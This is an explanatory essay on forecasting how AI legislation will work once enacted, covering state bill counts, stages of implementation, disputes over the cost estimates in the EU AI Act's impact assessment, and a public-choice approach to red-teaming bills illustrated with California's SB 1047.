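# Forecasting How AI Bills Will Work in Practice Before They Are Enacted

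## The stages between a bill and its effects

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) usually changes little on the day a governor or president signs it. Agencies still have to write detailed rules, companies have to work out what the rules require of them, and courts may strike down parts of the text. Legislators vote before any of this happens, so forecasting how a bill will work in practice means estimating what those agencies, companies and courts will do with it. Governments have long estimated what proposed laws will cost. AI bills are hard to forecast because the technology changes between the vote and the day the law applies, and because few AI laws have applied long enough for forecasters to learn much from them.

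### How many bills there are

Most AI lawmaking in the United States happens in the states, because Congress has passed no general AI statute. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for its clients, reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* that state lawmakers introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024, and that 99 of the 2024 bills became law. They introduced 1,208 and enacted 144 in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. By early summer 2026 they had introduced more than 1,500, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, compared with 121 at the same point a year earlier. The 2026 total will be higher, because California's governor signed a large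 batch in September.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) used a Vanderbilt University database and found 75 more new laws in 2025 than MultiState did, from a smaller pool of bills. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted only bills that could affect private companies' AI work, which reduced the pool to 210.

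| Count for 2025 | What it includes | Bills | Passed or enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything AI-related, down to task forces, budget items and self-driving cars | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Winters and Weiland, from the Vanderbilt database | All AI bills active in the states, as of August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI development and use | 210 | 20 | about 9% |
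| Winters and Weiland, from a privacy professionals' list | Bills that bind private organisations in general, across sectors | 56 | 6 | 11% |

The 12 percent pass rate is ordinary, since MultiState puts the average for all state bills below 15 percent. Of the 144 laws, MultiState found that 27 imposed no duty on anyone, 22 bound only government bodies, 67 targeted particular misuses of AI, chiefly deepfakes, and 28 placed specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. So about 2 percent of the bills introduced became laws that require such companies to do something new.

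### From signature to effects

A bill is enacted when it becomes law, by signature or final adoption, which happens after the legislature's vote. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. When *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) described it in mid-September, both chambers had passed it but Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet signed it. He did so by the 30 September deadline, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. He could have vetoed it, as Maine's governor did that year with a pause on building data centres that the legislature had passed.

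Implementation is everything people do to carry out a law after it is enacted. It often starts with rulemaking, in which an agency specifies what legislators left general. In August 2026, for example, Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for SB 189, the state's law on automated decisionmaking technology (software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people). The draft covers what developers must document, what a company must tell a person after an unfavourable decision, and that person's right to have a human review the decision.

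Some duties also need technical standards, meaning agreed measurements or procedures. Without them, a requirement to test a system for safety has no fixed meaning. For example, the American Leadership in AI Act, a bill in Congress, would set up a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to define technical metrics for AI safety, with $10 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, lists the bill in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

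The application date is the day from which people must comply with a law. Texas enacted its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, and the act applied from January 2026, according to *AI Law Center* (2025), a tracker run by the law firm Orrick. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires yearly outside audits of the most advanced AI models, but only from January 2028. Legislators can also move the date after the vote, as the European Union did with parts of its AI Act.

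Enforcement depends first on who has the power to act. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce SB 189. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law lets individuals sue, as its backers presumably intended, but Engine thinks this will invite bad-faith claims against small companies. Agencies can sometimes act without an AI law. Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine has alleged that a chatbot called Emilie practised medicine unlawfully, in a case followed by the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026).

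Courts can intervene at any time, sometimes before the application date. Federal judges blocked California's and Hawaii's laws on AI-generated election content, finding that the laws may violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. Another federal court declined to block California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

Compliance is what the companies covered by a law actually do. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to warn users that they are not talking to a human, and anyone can open the app and check for the warning. Other duties are much harder to observe from outside, as researchers found when they looked for the audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of employers who use hiring software. Epstein Becker Green points out that under most state AI laws a business that buys an AI tool has duties of its own,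 so its compliance may depend on what its contract requires the vendor to provide.

The last stage is measurable effects. For a chatbot warning, the effect that matters is fewer people coming to harm, and measuring it requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Brennen ran into this problem with an executive order. In December 2025 President Trump directed officials to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. If the threat worked, states with more money at stake should have enacted fewer AI laws, and the data on 1 July 2026 fit that prediction. States that had enacted an AI law averaged $742.2 million in broadband funding, compared with $920.9 million for states that had not. But California was about to enact AI laws, and counting it among the states with a law changes the averages to $873.7 million for those states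 and $779.6 million for the rest. Brennen concluded that no simple pattern was visible yet.

Predictions made before a law applies are called ex ante, and measurements taken after it has applied for long enough are called ex post. There is little ex post evidence on AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only 27 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 with consequences for private developers and users. Most of these laws now apply, but they have not applied for long.

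### Six things a forecast can be about

People who predict that a bill "will fail" may mean that it will not pass, that nobody will enforce it, or that it will do no good. Six forecasting questions are worth separating. The Illinois audit law is a useful example because only the first has been answered for it so far.

| Target | A question about Illinois's SB 315 | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Will the bill become law? (It did, in 2026.) | Legislators and the governor |
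| Survival of the text | Will the audit duty read the same in January 2028? | Later legislators, Congress, judges |
| Timing | Will the audits start in January 2028? | The same people, and any agency that has to prepare |
| Enforcement | Will the state bring a case by the end of 2029? | Enforcement officials |
| Compliance | What share of covered developers will have had an audit by the end of 2028? | Developers and auditors |
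| Costs or benefits | What will an audit cost, and will it find dangers the developer had missed? | Nobody decides this; someone has to measure it |

Real forecasts often mix these stages. *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What’s Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025), published in July by the law firm Debevoise, reported doubts that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would take effect as drafted and on schedule. "As drafted" concerns survival and "on schedule" concerns timing. The governor had signed the act the year before, so passage was no longer in question. Both doubts proved right when the legislature replaced the act in May 2026, before it had applied.

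Passage is probably the easiest of the six targets to forecast, because a known group of people decides it by a known date and most bills fail. A forecaster who predicted failure for all 1,208 of MultiState's bills would have been right 88 percent of the time, but those forecasts would not have helped predict how the 144 that became law would work. The other five targets depend on people who do not vote on the bill or who take part in a later vote.

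There is also a selection effect, because sponsors often get a bill through by removing requirements. The final Texas act had lost many of the duties on private companies that had first drawn attention to it, and Connecticut passed an AI bill in 2026 only after two broader attempts had failed. A bill's chance of passing can therefore rise as its likely effects shrink. A lopsided vote is some evidence that a law will last. The Colorado Senate approved SB 189 by 34 to 1, and legislators who agree to that extent seem less likely to repeal the law soon. But that inference depends on the margin and on how little the bill now requires of companies, so a 90 percent chance of passage would not support it on its own.

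### An invented example

Take an invented bill, with invented numbers, that requires companies to audit their hiring software, and suppose that it passes. There is a 0.6 chance that its text survives to the application date. If it does, there is a 0.7 chance that the agency is ready to enforce it. If both hold, half of the covered firms comply. The expected share of firms that comply with the law as written is then

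0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

None of the three inputs is especially pessimistic, but together they give an expected compliance of 0.21, about a fifth of what the legislators who voted for this bill had in mind. Including a 0.9 chance of enactment would lower the figure only to 0.19.

The 0.21 is an average of two outcomes. Half the firms comply in 42 cases out of 100, and none comply with the original text in the other 58. Assuming zero compliance in those 58 cases is too pessimistic, because some firms obey a law whether or not the agency is ready. If a fifth of firms did so whenever the text survived but the agency was unprepared, the expected share would rise by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, to about 0.25.

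The multiplication also assumes that 0.7 is the agency's chance of being ready *given that the text has survived*. Separate estimates of survival and readiness would not determine the chance of both. If those estimates were 0.6 and 0.7, the chance of both could be as low as 0.3, or as high as 0.6 if the agency is ready whenever the text survives. Expected compliance would then be between 0.15 and 0.30. Survival and readiness probably go together, since legislators who see an unprepared agency have a reason to postpone the law or rewrite it.

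### Five positions and where they part

Five broad answers are on offer to the question of what legislators should do about all this.

- Supporters of impact assessments want an official estimate of a bill's costs, benefits and alternatives before the vote, and the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), from a free-market think tank, contains the complaint that drives many of them: lawmakers have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of AI rules.
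- Supporters of red-teaming want someone to read the draft as a person trying to abuse, overextend or evade it would, and Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, come near this when they map a bill's definitions to find circular ones that may open loopholes.
- Supporters of prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, among them the economist Robin Hanson and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, want many people to put probabilities on specific outcomes and to keep score.
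- Supporters of structured expert judgement, such as the mathematician Roger Cooke, want a fixed procedure for drawing numbers from a few specialists and combining them, with more weight for those who do well on questions with known answers.
- Supporters of adaptable laws doubt that detailed forecasts are worth the trouble and would rather learn as they go, for instance through a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state relaxes its rules for a company's trial so that officials can find out which rules they need, an idea the libertarian Cato Institute has described with approval.

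People who try to anticipate how AI bills will work disagree about costs and enforcement. They dispute whether anyone can estimate what a legal duty will cost before an agency has written the rules that define it. Assessors think a rough range is better than nothing, while supporters of adaptable laws think a trial would produce a better estimate. On enforcement, forecasters try to predict what officials will probably do, while red-teamers look for what the text would allow a hostile or overzealous official to do, which matters even if it is unlikely.

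A careful cost estimate loses most of its value if the legislature rewrites the bill before its rules apply. A forecaster can estimate the probability of a rewrite, while a supporter of adaptable laws sees that probability as a reason to build a review into the law from the start.

A forecast can lead legislators to change the bill, which makes the forecast harder to judge. A red-teamer who points out a loophole hopes that legislators will close it, and considers the work a success if the predicted abuse never happens. But the amendment also prevents anyone from scoring the forecast, because the forecast was about the earlier text.

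## The case for impact assessments

Regulatory economists' best argument for impact assessments, the official estimates of a bill's costs, benefits and alternatives, is that officials who publish a number must also publish the assumptions behind it, which critics can then challenge. Few of these economists would claim that the estimates are usually accurate. Haataja and Bryson made a similar point in their 2021 paper *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, arguing that working out costs brings up assumptions people would otherwise overlook. Legislators who say a bill will cost €6,000 per product and reach a tenth of products have made two claims that critics can check and may find false, which they would not have done by calling the bill "balanced".

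The European Union's AI Act is the fullest test of this argument so far. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a long impact assessment with its proposal in April 2021, and outsiders have criticized the assessment's assumptions ever since.

### How an assessment works

Assessors start with the baseline and count only departures from it, so a duty that another statute already imposes adds no cost. They then estimate how many firms the law covers and what a firm starting from nothing would spend to meet every requirement. European officials usually do this with the Standard Cost Model, listing the tasks a requirement creates, estimating the hours each takes, and multiplying by an hourly wage. Finally, they subtract the business-as-usual factor, the share of the requirements that firms would meet anyway.

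total cost = firms covered × cost per firm × (1 − business-as-usual factor)

Take again the invented bill that requires audits of hiring software. Suppose that 2,000 firms use such software, that an audit costs $30,000, and that a fifth of the firms already pay for one. The bill then costs 2,000 × $30,000 × 0.8, or $48 million. Because the inputs are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the total in proportion. If the bill's definition also covers spreadsheets that rank applicants, raising the number of firms to 6,000, the cost triples to $144 million even if the estimated audit price is correct. The business-as-usual factor, here 0.8, is probably the least certain input, since nobody can observe what firms would have done without the law.

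Assessors estimate benefits the same way, multiplying the harm expected without the law by the share the law would prevent and the value of preventing it. Benefits are usually harder to estimate because harms such as a job applicant's unfair rejection have no market price. The assessors then do the same for the alternatives, such as a weaker law or a voluntary scheme, and someone outside the drafting team checks the result.

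The Regulatory Scrutiny Board does that check at the European Commission. Its nine full-time members are a Commission director-general, who chairs it, four senior Commission officials and four outside experts. The Commission normally needs a positive opinion from the Board, with or without reservations, before it can adopt a proposal that has an impact assessment. A negative opinion sends the draft back to the department that wrote it. After two negative opinions, only a Commission vice-president can put the proposal to the commissioners for a decision.

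Most American state legislators vote on AI bills without an impact assessment. They usually get a fiscal note, in which legislative or budget staff estimate the bill's effect on government spending and revenue. If a bill would cost companies $500 million but only require the state to pay two more salaries, its fiscal note can show a very small cost. For the AI Act, a fiscal note would have covered little more than the staff of the new authorities, which the Commission estimated at 1 to 25 full-time officials per member state and five at EU level.

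California's Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment (SRIA) covers effects on businesses, jobs and investment as well as government. It compares alternatives, and the state's Department of Finance comments on it. But agencies prepare it for their own major regulations, those with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. California's privacy agency, for example, had to prepare one for its rules on automated decisionmaking technology. An SRIA can improve such rules, but it comes too late to inform the legislature's vote on the statute they carry out.

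### What the Commission estimated in 2021

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimates the cost of each of five sets of requirements, assuming that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier |
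| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Only suppliers that do not already test for these |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | The organisation using the system |
| All five | €29,277 | |

The Commission treated robustness and accuracy as business as usual, because a company has to make sure its product works whether or not a law requires it. It left human oversight out of the suppliers' total because users pay for it. The three remaining rows come to about €10,000. The Commission expected companies to do roughly a third of that work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It called this "roughly 4-5%" of the €170,000 development cost, but it is 3.5 to 4.1 percent.

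To estimate the cost for the whole economy, the Commission applied its 4 to 5 percent figure for a single system to €65 billion, the top of its forecast range for AI investment in the EU in 2025. The total would be about €3 billion if the law covered every AI system. But the heaviest duties would fall only on high-risk systems, meaning those in uses the law singles out, such as hiring or credit. The Commission assumed that these would be 5 to 15 percent of all systems, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million a year. It added about €100 million for verification, since some systems would need an outside body to review their documents at €3,000 to €7,500 each.

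The Commission's comparison of options depends almost entirely on its assumption that few AI systems would count as high-risk. It estimated that regulating every AI system would cost about €3 billion a year, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for verification. A voluntary label would cost between nothing and €3 billion, depending on how many companies signed up. The Commission gave no figure for a series of separate laws on particular uses, because the cost would depend on what each law required. It chose a single law for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The cost per regulated system is the same under this option as under regulating everything, so the whole estimated saving comes from the assumption that the law would cover few systems.

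The Commission did not base its 5 to 15 percent estimate of the high-risk share on a survey. It admitted that it could not estimate the costs precisely because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. It argued that the share should be small because the list was meant for exceptional cases. Readers of the assessment could see how weak this reasoning was, which is the benefit the economists expect from impact assessments.

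### The Board's objections

In its opinion on the meeting of 16 December 2020, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the first draft. It wrote that the options had too little content and that the costs for regulated systems were unclear and might keep small firms out of the market. It asked the drafters to justify the list of high-risk systems, explain how anyone could reliably identify high risks in a technology that keeps changing, and make clear what success would look like.

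The department resubmitted a revised draft in February 2021, and the Board gave a positive opinion in March. The Board's main remaining complaint was that the drafters had not justified their cost levels or named their sources. It also wanted them to discuss where and why their figures differed from those in the supporting study, which the Commission had paid outside consultants to produce. Within months, people were arguing publicly about that difference.

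The tables attached to the Board's opinion also list the draft's four benefits, none with a figure: fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, more trust and legal certainty, wider use of AI, and more beneficial applications. The drafters marked the first and last "not quantifiable" and the other two "not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone with far more data, or many more assumptions, could in theory put a number on them.

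### €31 billion or a few hundred million

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, published a much larger estimate. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated that the act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that a small company with one high-risk product would face costs of up to €400,000. Mueller said the calculation started from the Commission's own impact assessment.

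CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had written the supporting study with two consultancies, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had applied the study's highest figure, an overhead of 17 percent, to all AI spending. That figure is the overhead for a company that does not already meet any of the five sets of requirements. It matches the Commission's table, since €29,277 is 17.2 percent of €170,000. But the main duties fall only on high-risk systems, which the study took to be a tenth of the total, and most companies already meet some of the requirements.

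The size of each correction can be worked out from the Commission's own figures, taking €65 billion as the year's AI spending.

| What the overhead includes | Overhead | On all AI spending | On a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets of requirements | 17.2% | €11.2 billion | €1.12 billion |
| Without robustness and accuracy, as business as usual | 10.9% | €7.1 billion | €0.71 billion |
| Also without human oversight, which users pay for | 6.3% | €4.1 billion | €0.41 billion |
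| Also without the third of the remainder that firms would spend anyway | 4.2% | €2.7 billion | €0.27 billion |

The top of the third column is close to Mueller's €10.9 billion, and the bottom of the last column is in the middle of the Commission's range. They differ by a factor of about 41. A factor of ten comes from counting only the tenth of spending that the law would cover, which leaves €1.12 billion. Subtracting business-as-usual costs removes about €0.55 billion of that. Leaving out human oversight removes another €0.30 billion, but organisations that use high-risk systems would still pay for it, so this step is a decision about whose costs to count.

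CEPS was right about the tenfold error. Mueller applied a cost for high-risk systems to software that the law would barely regulate. Mueller also counted about 35 percent of the economy by value as "high risk" by adding up whole sectors, such as education, when the proposal listed only particular uses within them, such as software that grades students or decides admissions. Haataja and Bryson saw the same confusion over sources and pointed out that the Commission relied on the supporting study but left out some of its cost categories, so readers had to treat the two documents separately.

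Mueller had a better case on quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. The Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one. CEPS estimated that setting one up from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller's €400,000 is probably the upper setup estimate plus one year of maintenance. The Commission left this cost out. Its staff, as quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), answered that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures and that including the cost would be "misleading".

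The Commission's total depends on a business-as-usual factor of nearly 100 percent for the most expensive item, the quality management system, which means it assumes that almost all high-risk suppliers would have one even without the law. This is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which has needed these procedures for years, but much less so for a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications. Building a system from nothing would cost a supplier €193,000 to €330,000, more than the Commission's figure of €174,000 for the average yearly value added of a small or medium-sized firm. If only one high-risk supplier in ten had to do this, the average cost per supplier would rise by €19,300 to €33,000, roughly three to five times the €6,000 to €7,000 that the Commission counted.

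Based on the Commission's figures, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules spread abroad, put the extra cost of developing a high-risk system at 6 to 10 percent, because it added verification to the 4 to 5 percent. It compared this with the supporting study's "up to 17%". Careful readers of the two official documents could therefore reach overhead estimates that differed by a factor of two or three.

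### How many systems are high-risk

In the article ITIF carried, Mueller said the debate rested on the share of AI systems that would count as high-risk, and some legislators shared this concern. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, asked the coordinators of two parliamentary committees to seek a substitute study from the Parliament's own assessment unit. Voss thought the definition of high-risk was too broad to cover only 10 percent of AI systems.

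Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) then classified real German AI systems under the 2021 draft in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, and found that the law would regulate about 30 percent of them. That share is not directly comparable with the Commission's, because the law can regulate a system without treating it as high-risk, for instance by requiring a chatbot to identify itself as a chatbot.

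appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) is the better-known test. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library and put each through four questions: whether it was AI under the draft, whether the law applied to it, whether the law banned it, and whether it was high-risk. It found 19 high-risk systems (18 percent), 44 low-risk ones (42 percent) and one that the law might ban. For the other 42 it could not tell. The high-risk share was therefore somewhere between 18 and 58 percent, and even the bottom of that range is above the Commission's maximum.

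The sample explains part of the excess. appliedAI drew about ten systems from each of ten business functions, regardless of how many systems companies actually use in each. The mix matters because nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk. Partner companies also helped design the method, and they had an interest in showing that the draft was unclear. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* warns that the 2023 work came before Article 6(3), a filter that legislators later added to exempt some systems in listed uses. The 42 unclear cases seem to me the more damaging result, because the classifiers had the text and could not apply it to two systems in five.

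The largest classification so far is appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026). Researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German start-ups, classified them with a language model and had lawyers review the results. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk. The researchers concluded that the 5 to 15 percent estimate does not hold for German AI start-ups.

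However, they counted each start-up by its riskiest use, while the Commission's percentage refers to systems. The start-ups had about four uses each, or roughly 2,200 across all 559. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, high-risk uses would be about 6.5 percent of the total, which is within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25 percent. They also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would lower the figure. Their result is compatible with the Commission's assumption, though it makes the bottom of the range look unlikely.

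At the Commission's overhead of 4.2 percent, the yearly cost would be about €0.7 billion with a 25 percent share and €1.6 billion with a 58 percent share. The second figure is three times the Commission's maximum and about a seventh of Mueller's. Mueller therefore overstated the importance of coverage, because no plausible share would raise the Commission's total to €10.9 billion without a much higher cost per system.

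Nobody can yet settle what share of AI systems is high-risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission has not set out a specific method for calculating risk, either in the 2021 assessment or in its later guidelines. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk only in May 2026, five years after the estimate, and took comments until 23 June. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, so there are no actual compliance costs yet to compare with the forecast.

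### The same assumptions in 2025

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and estimated how much they would save. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still uses 5 to 15 percent as the high-risk share, with 10 percent as the midpoint, and does not mention appliedAI's results in the calculation. The estimate starts with 1.65 million EU enterprises with ten or more employees, of which 13.5 percent use AI. The Commission assumes that a third of those also develop AI and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems, which leaves 7,425 companies.

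Impact assessments include their calculations, so outsiders can check them. For example, the Commission estimated how many small mid-caps, companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms, would be covered. Its inputs are 38,000 such companies, of which 41 percent use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of those developers are covered. That makes about 520 companies, but the document gives 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41 percent. The error amounts to only about €1.5 million a year.

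Another line matters more. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost 34 percent more if companies had to manage without agreed technical standards, or €68 million to €204 million a year. It took this from a survey in which 20 percent of respondents expected costs to rise by over 80 percent, 13.33 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 26.67 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The rest gave no figure. The 34 percent is presumably this sum:

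0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 = 34

The average counts the 40 percent of companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, it is about 57 percent, and the yearly cost becomes €113 million to €340 million. All the shares are multiples of one fifteenth, so as few as 15 companies may have answered.

The biggest saving, €222.75 million a year, comes from dropping a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. The Parliament and the member states added this duty during negotiations, so the 2021 assessment did not cover it. The Commission later estimated that the duty cost about as much each year as all the high-risk duties in the original proposal. It assumed a cost of €1,000 per company, and the resulting figure makes up between half and three quarters of the total savings claimed for the package.

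An assessment of a proposal can miss a large part of the law that legislators enact. For example, in 2021 the Commission expected to need five officials at EU level. In 2025 it expected to need 55 just to supervise systems built on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, a job that the original proposal did not include. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported that missing standards and late appointments of national authorities had made the burden heavier than first expected.

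### Assessments of other digital laws

The Commission did not quantify the AI Act's benefits. It tried to do so for other digital laws, but its critics were no more satisfied. The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in 2026, is meant to expand European computing capacity and move sensitive public work to "sovereign" cloud providers. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) rejected the act's impact assessment in January, calling its ratios of benefits to costs implausible. It also rejected the revised version because the benefits still looked too high, the costs of switching providers were incomplete, and the results appeared to depend on arbitrary assumptions, including one about how much market share European firms would gain.

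Under the Board's rules, a second negative opinion is final in most cases. The department nevertheless submitted a third version on 30 April, and the Board gave it a positive opinion and asked the department to add the costs of migration to the summary table. The Board evidently cannot stop a proposal that the Commission's leaders want. But it got the assessment changed twice and published its reasons, so members of the Parliament can see which numbers it distrusted.

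*Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook* (Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel, 2025) found a similar weakness in the assessments of two earlier laws. One of them, the Digital Services Act, governs how online platforms handle illegal content. The Commission argued that common rules would raise trust, which would raise demand and investment and so grow the EU economy. It used an input-output model, which traces how extra demand in one industry spreads to its suppliers. Such a model can estimate the effects of higher demand but not whether the law would raise demand, which the Commission assumed.

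For the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, the Commission assumed that the rules would work, that the platforms would then spend more on research and less on buying rivals, and that growth would follow. Bassini and colleagues also objected that the Commission had ignored the cost of adding new rules to existing ones. Amazon, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which must obey the Act, supported their project, though the researchers state that the companies are not responsible for its contents. The criticism of the growth assumptions does not depend on who funded it, because the Commission itself conceded that its figures for the Digital Services Act assumed a gain in users' confidence.

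Their remedies would strengthen assessments. They want the Commission to publish drafts for comment before the Board sees them, and to give orders of magnitude where exact figures would mislead. They also want the Parliament and the member states to assess any substantial amendments they make, which would have required an assessment of the AI Act's duty on staff knowledge.

### Costs in euros, rights in words

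Many defenders of regulation think impact assessment is biased because companies can document their costs for officials, while someone whom a faulty system wrongly turned down for a loan may never find out. The AI Act's tables look like an example, with euro figures for businesses and "not quantifiable" for citizens. Pircher (2023), in *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, argued that the Board's structure and priorities point to a potential bias towards large industry, and that its power to issue a second negative opinion amounts to a veto by unelected experts. The Board issued four such opinions in 2022. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the campaign group LobbyControl commissioned the study, which drew on official documents, press and interest-group reports and seven interviews. It is better evidence that critics distrust the Board than that the Board's opinions have changed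 laws in industry's favour.

The 2025 amendments support the objection more strongly. The Commission estimated that they would save businesses and public authorities a total of €297 million to €433 million a year, but put no value on what others might lose from weaker duties. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised these estimates as one-sided and noted that the package had no comprehensive assessment of its effects, although parts of it could weaken safeguards for fundamental rights.

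Economists reply that an empty cell in the benefits column does not mean the benefit is zero, and the Commission proposed the AI Act even though four of those cells were empty. The Board's record on the Cloud and AI Development Act also suggests that it objects to inflated benefits and missing costs even when European industry stands to gain. And legislators can use a cost figure without putting a monetary value on a right, by doing a break-even analysis, which asks how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

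For the AI Act, the Commission's highest estimate was €500 million a year for compliance plus €100 million for verification, or €1.33 per person across about 450 million people. Legislators can decide whether protection from a biased hiring system is worth more than that without knowing its exact value in euros. Counting all five sets of requirements on a tenth of AI spending raises the figure to about €2.70 per person. Mueller's €10.9 billion works out to €24 per person, which makes the decision harder.

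## The case for red-teaming bills

When the European Commission estimated the costs of the AI Act, it assumed that officials and companies would apply the Act roughly as its drafters meant it. People who red-team bills drop that assumption. In computer security, a red team attacks its own side's system to find the weak points before an enemy does, and AI companies do the same to their models. In August 2024 Neil Chilson, a lawyer, computer scientist and former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed red-teaming legislation. His essay *Red Teaming AI Legislation* argues that laws may need it more than models do, because engineers can usually fix a model quickly, while legislators can take years to amend a statute.

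### Reading a bill as its enforcers would

The argument draws on public choice theory, which assumes that officials respond to incentives as other people do. Legislators gain from passing a bill because they can take credit for dealing with the problem, and their part is then mostly over. Enforcers gain from winning cases, preferably against large defendants, and a settlement counts as a win. Companies often settle even when they think the law is on their side, because litigation is expensive. Chilson reports that the FTC settles the overwhelming majority of its cases over unfair or deceptive practices, usually with a consent order that binds the company for twenty years. In those cases no judge decides what the statute means, so the enforcer's reading prevails.

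A red-teamer picks an actor, states what that actor wants, searches the bill's clauses for a reading that would deliver it, and proposes wording that blocks that reading. For example, the invented bill that requires companies to audit their hiring software might call for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. The red-teamer picks an auditor who wants to keep the same client next year, and finds that a firm earning most of its income from the software's vendor could sign the audit. The red-teamer then proposes barring anyone the vendor has paid in the past two years. A cost estimate would not have exposed the problem, because the audit costs $30,000 whoever signs it.

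### What SB 1047 required

Chilson's example was SB 1047, California's bill on the largest AI models, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2024. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. The bill required a developer, before training, to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill also required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance and, from 2026, an outside auditor to check compliance every year. It let the attorney general sue over violations.

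The bill listed three specific kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it

It then added a fourth kind, "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

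Chilson thought SB 1047 resembled an FTC consent order, with its reports, audits and promises about future conduct. The FTC imposes such an order on one company that it has accused of breaking the law. The bill would have imposed similar terms on every large developer from the start.

### A prosecutor after an outage

In Chilson's first scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends a faulty update to millions of Californian computers, which then fail to start. Airlines and a power company lose systems, the damage comes to $400 million, and a woman suffers kidney damage when her home dialysis machine stops. A small subcontractor's tool, which ran on a large developer's covered model, had checked the update. The prosecutor wants a big case and has three possible defendants. The security company did not develop a model and the subcontractor has little money, so the prosecutor chooses the AI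 developer and begins with every document the developer has filed under the law.

The table follows the prosecutor through the text. The last column gives the answers that a developer's lawyer could draw from the same clauses.

| Clause | The prosecutor's reading | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critical harm starts at $500 million of damage, but includes harms of "comparable severity" | $400 million is comparable | The three listed harms involve weapons, attacks or crimes, and a faulty update is none of these |
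| Harm does not count if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause it | The model checked the code and missed the fault | The update would have stopped the computers even if no model had checked it |
| The developer must take reasonable care | The outage happened, so the care was inadequate | The bill listed four considerations for judging care, such as how the protocol compares with those of rivals, and the outcome was not one of them |

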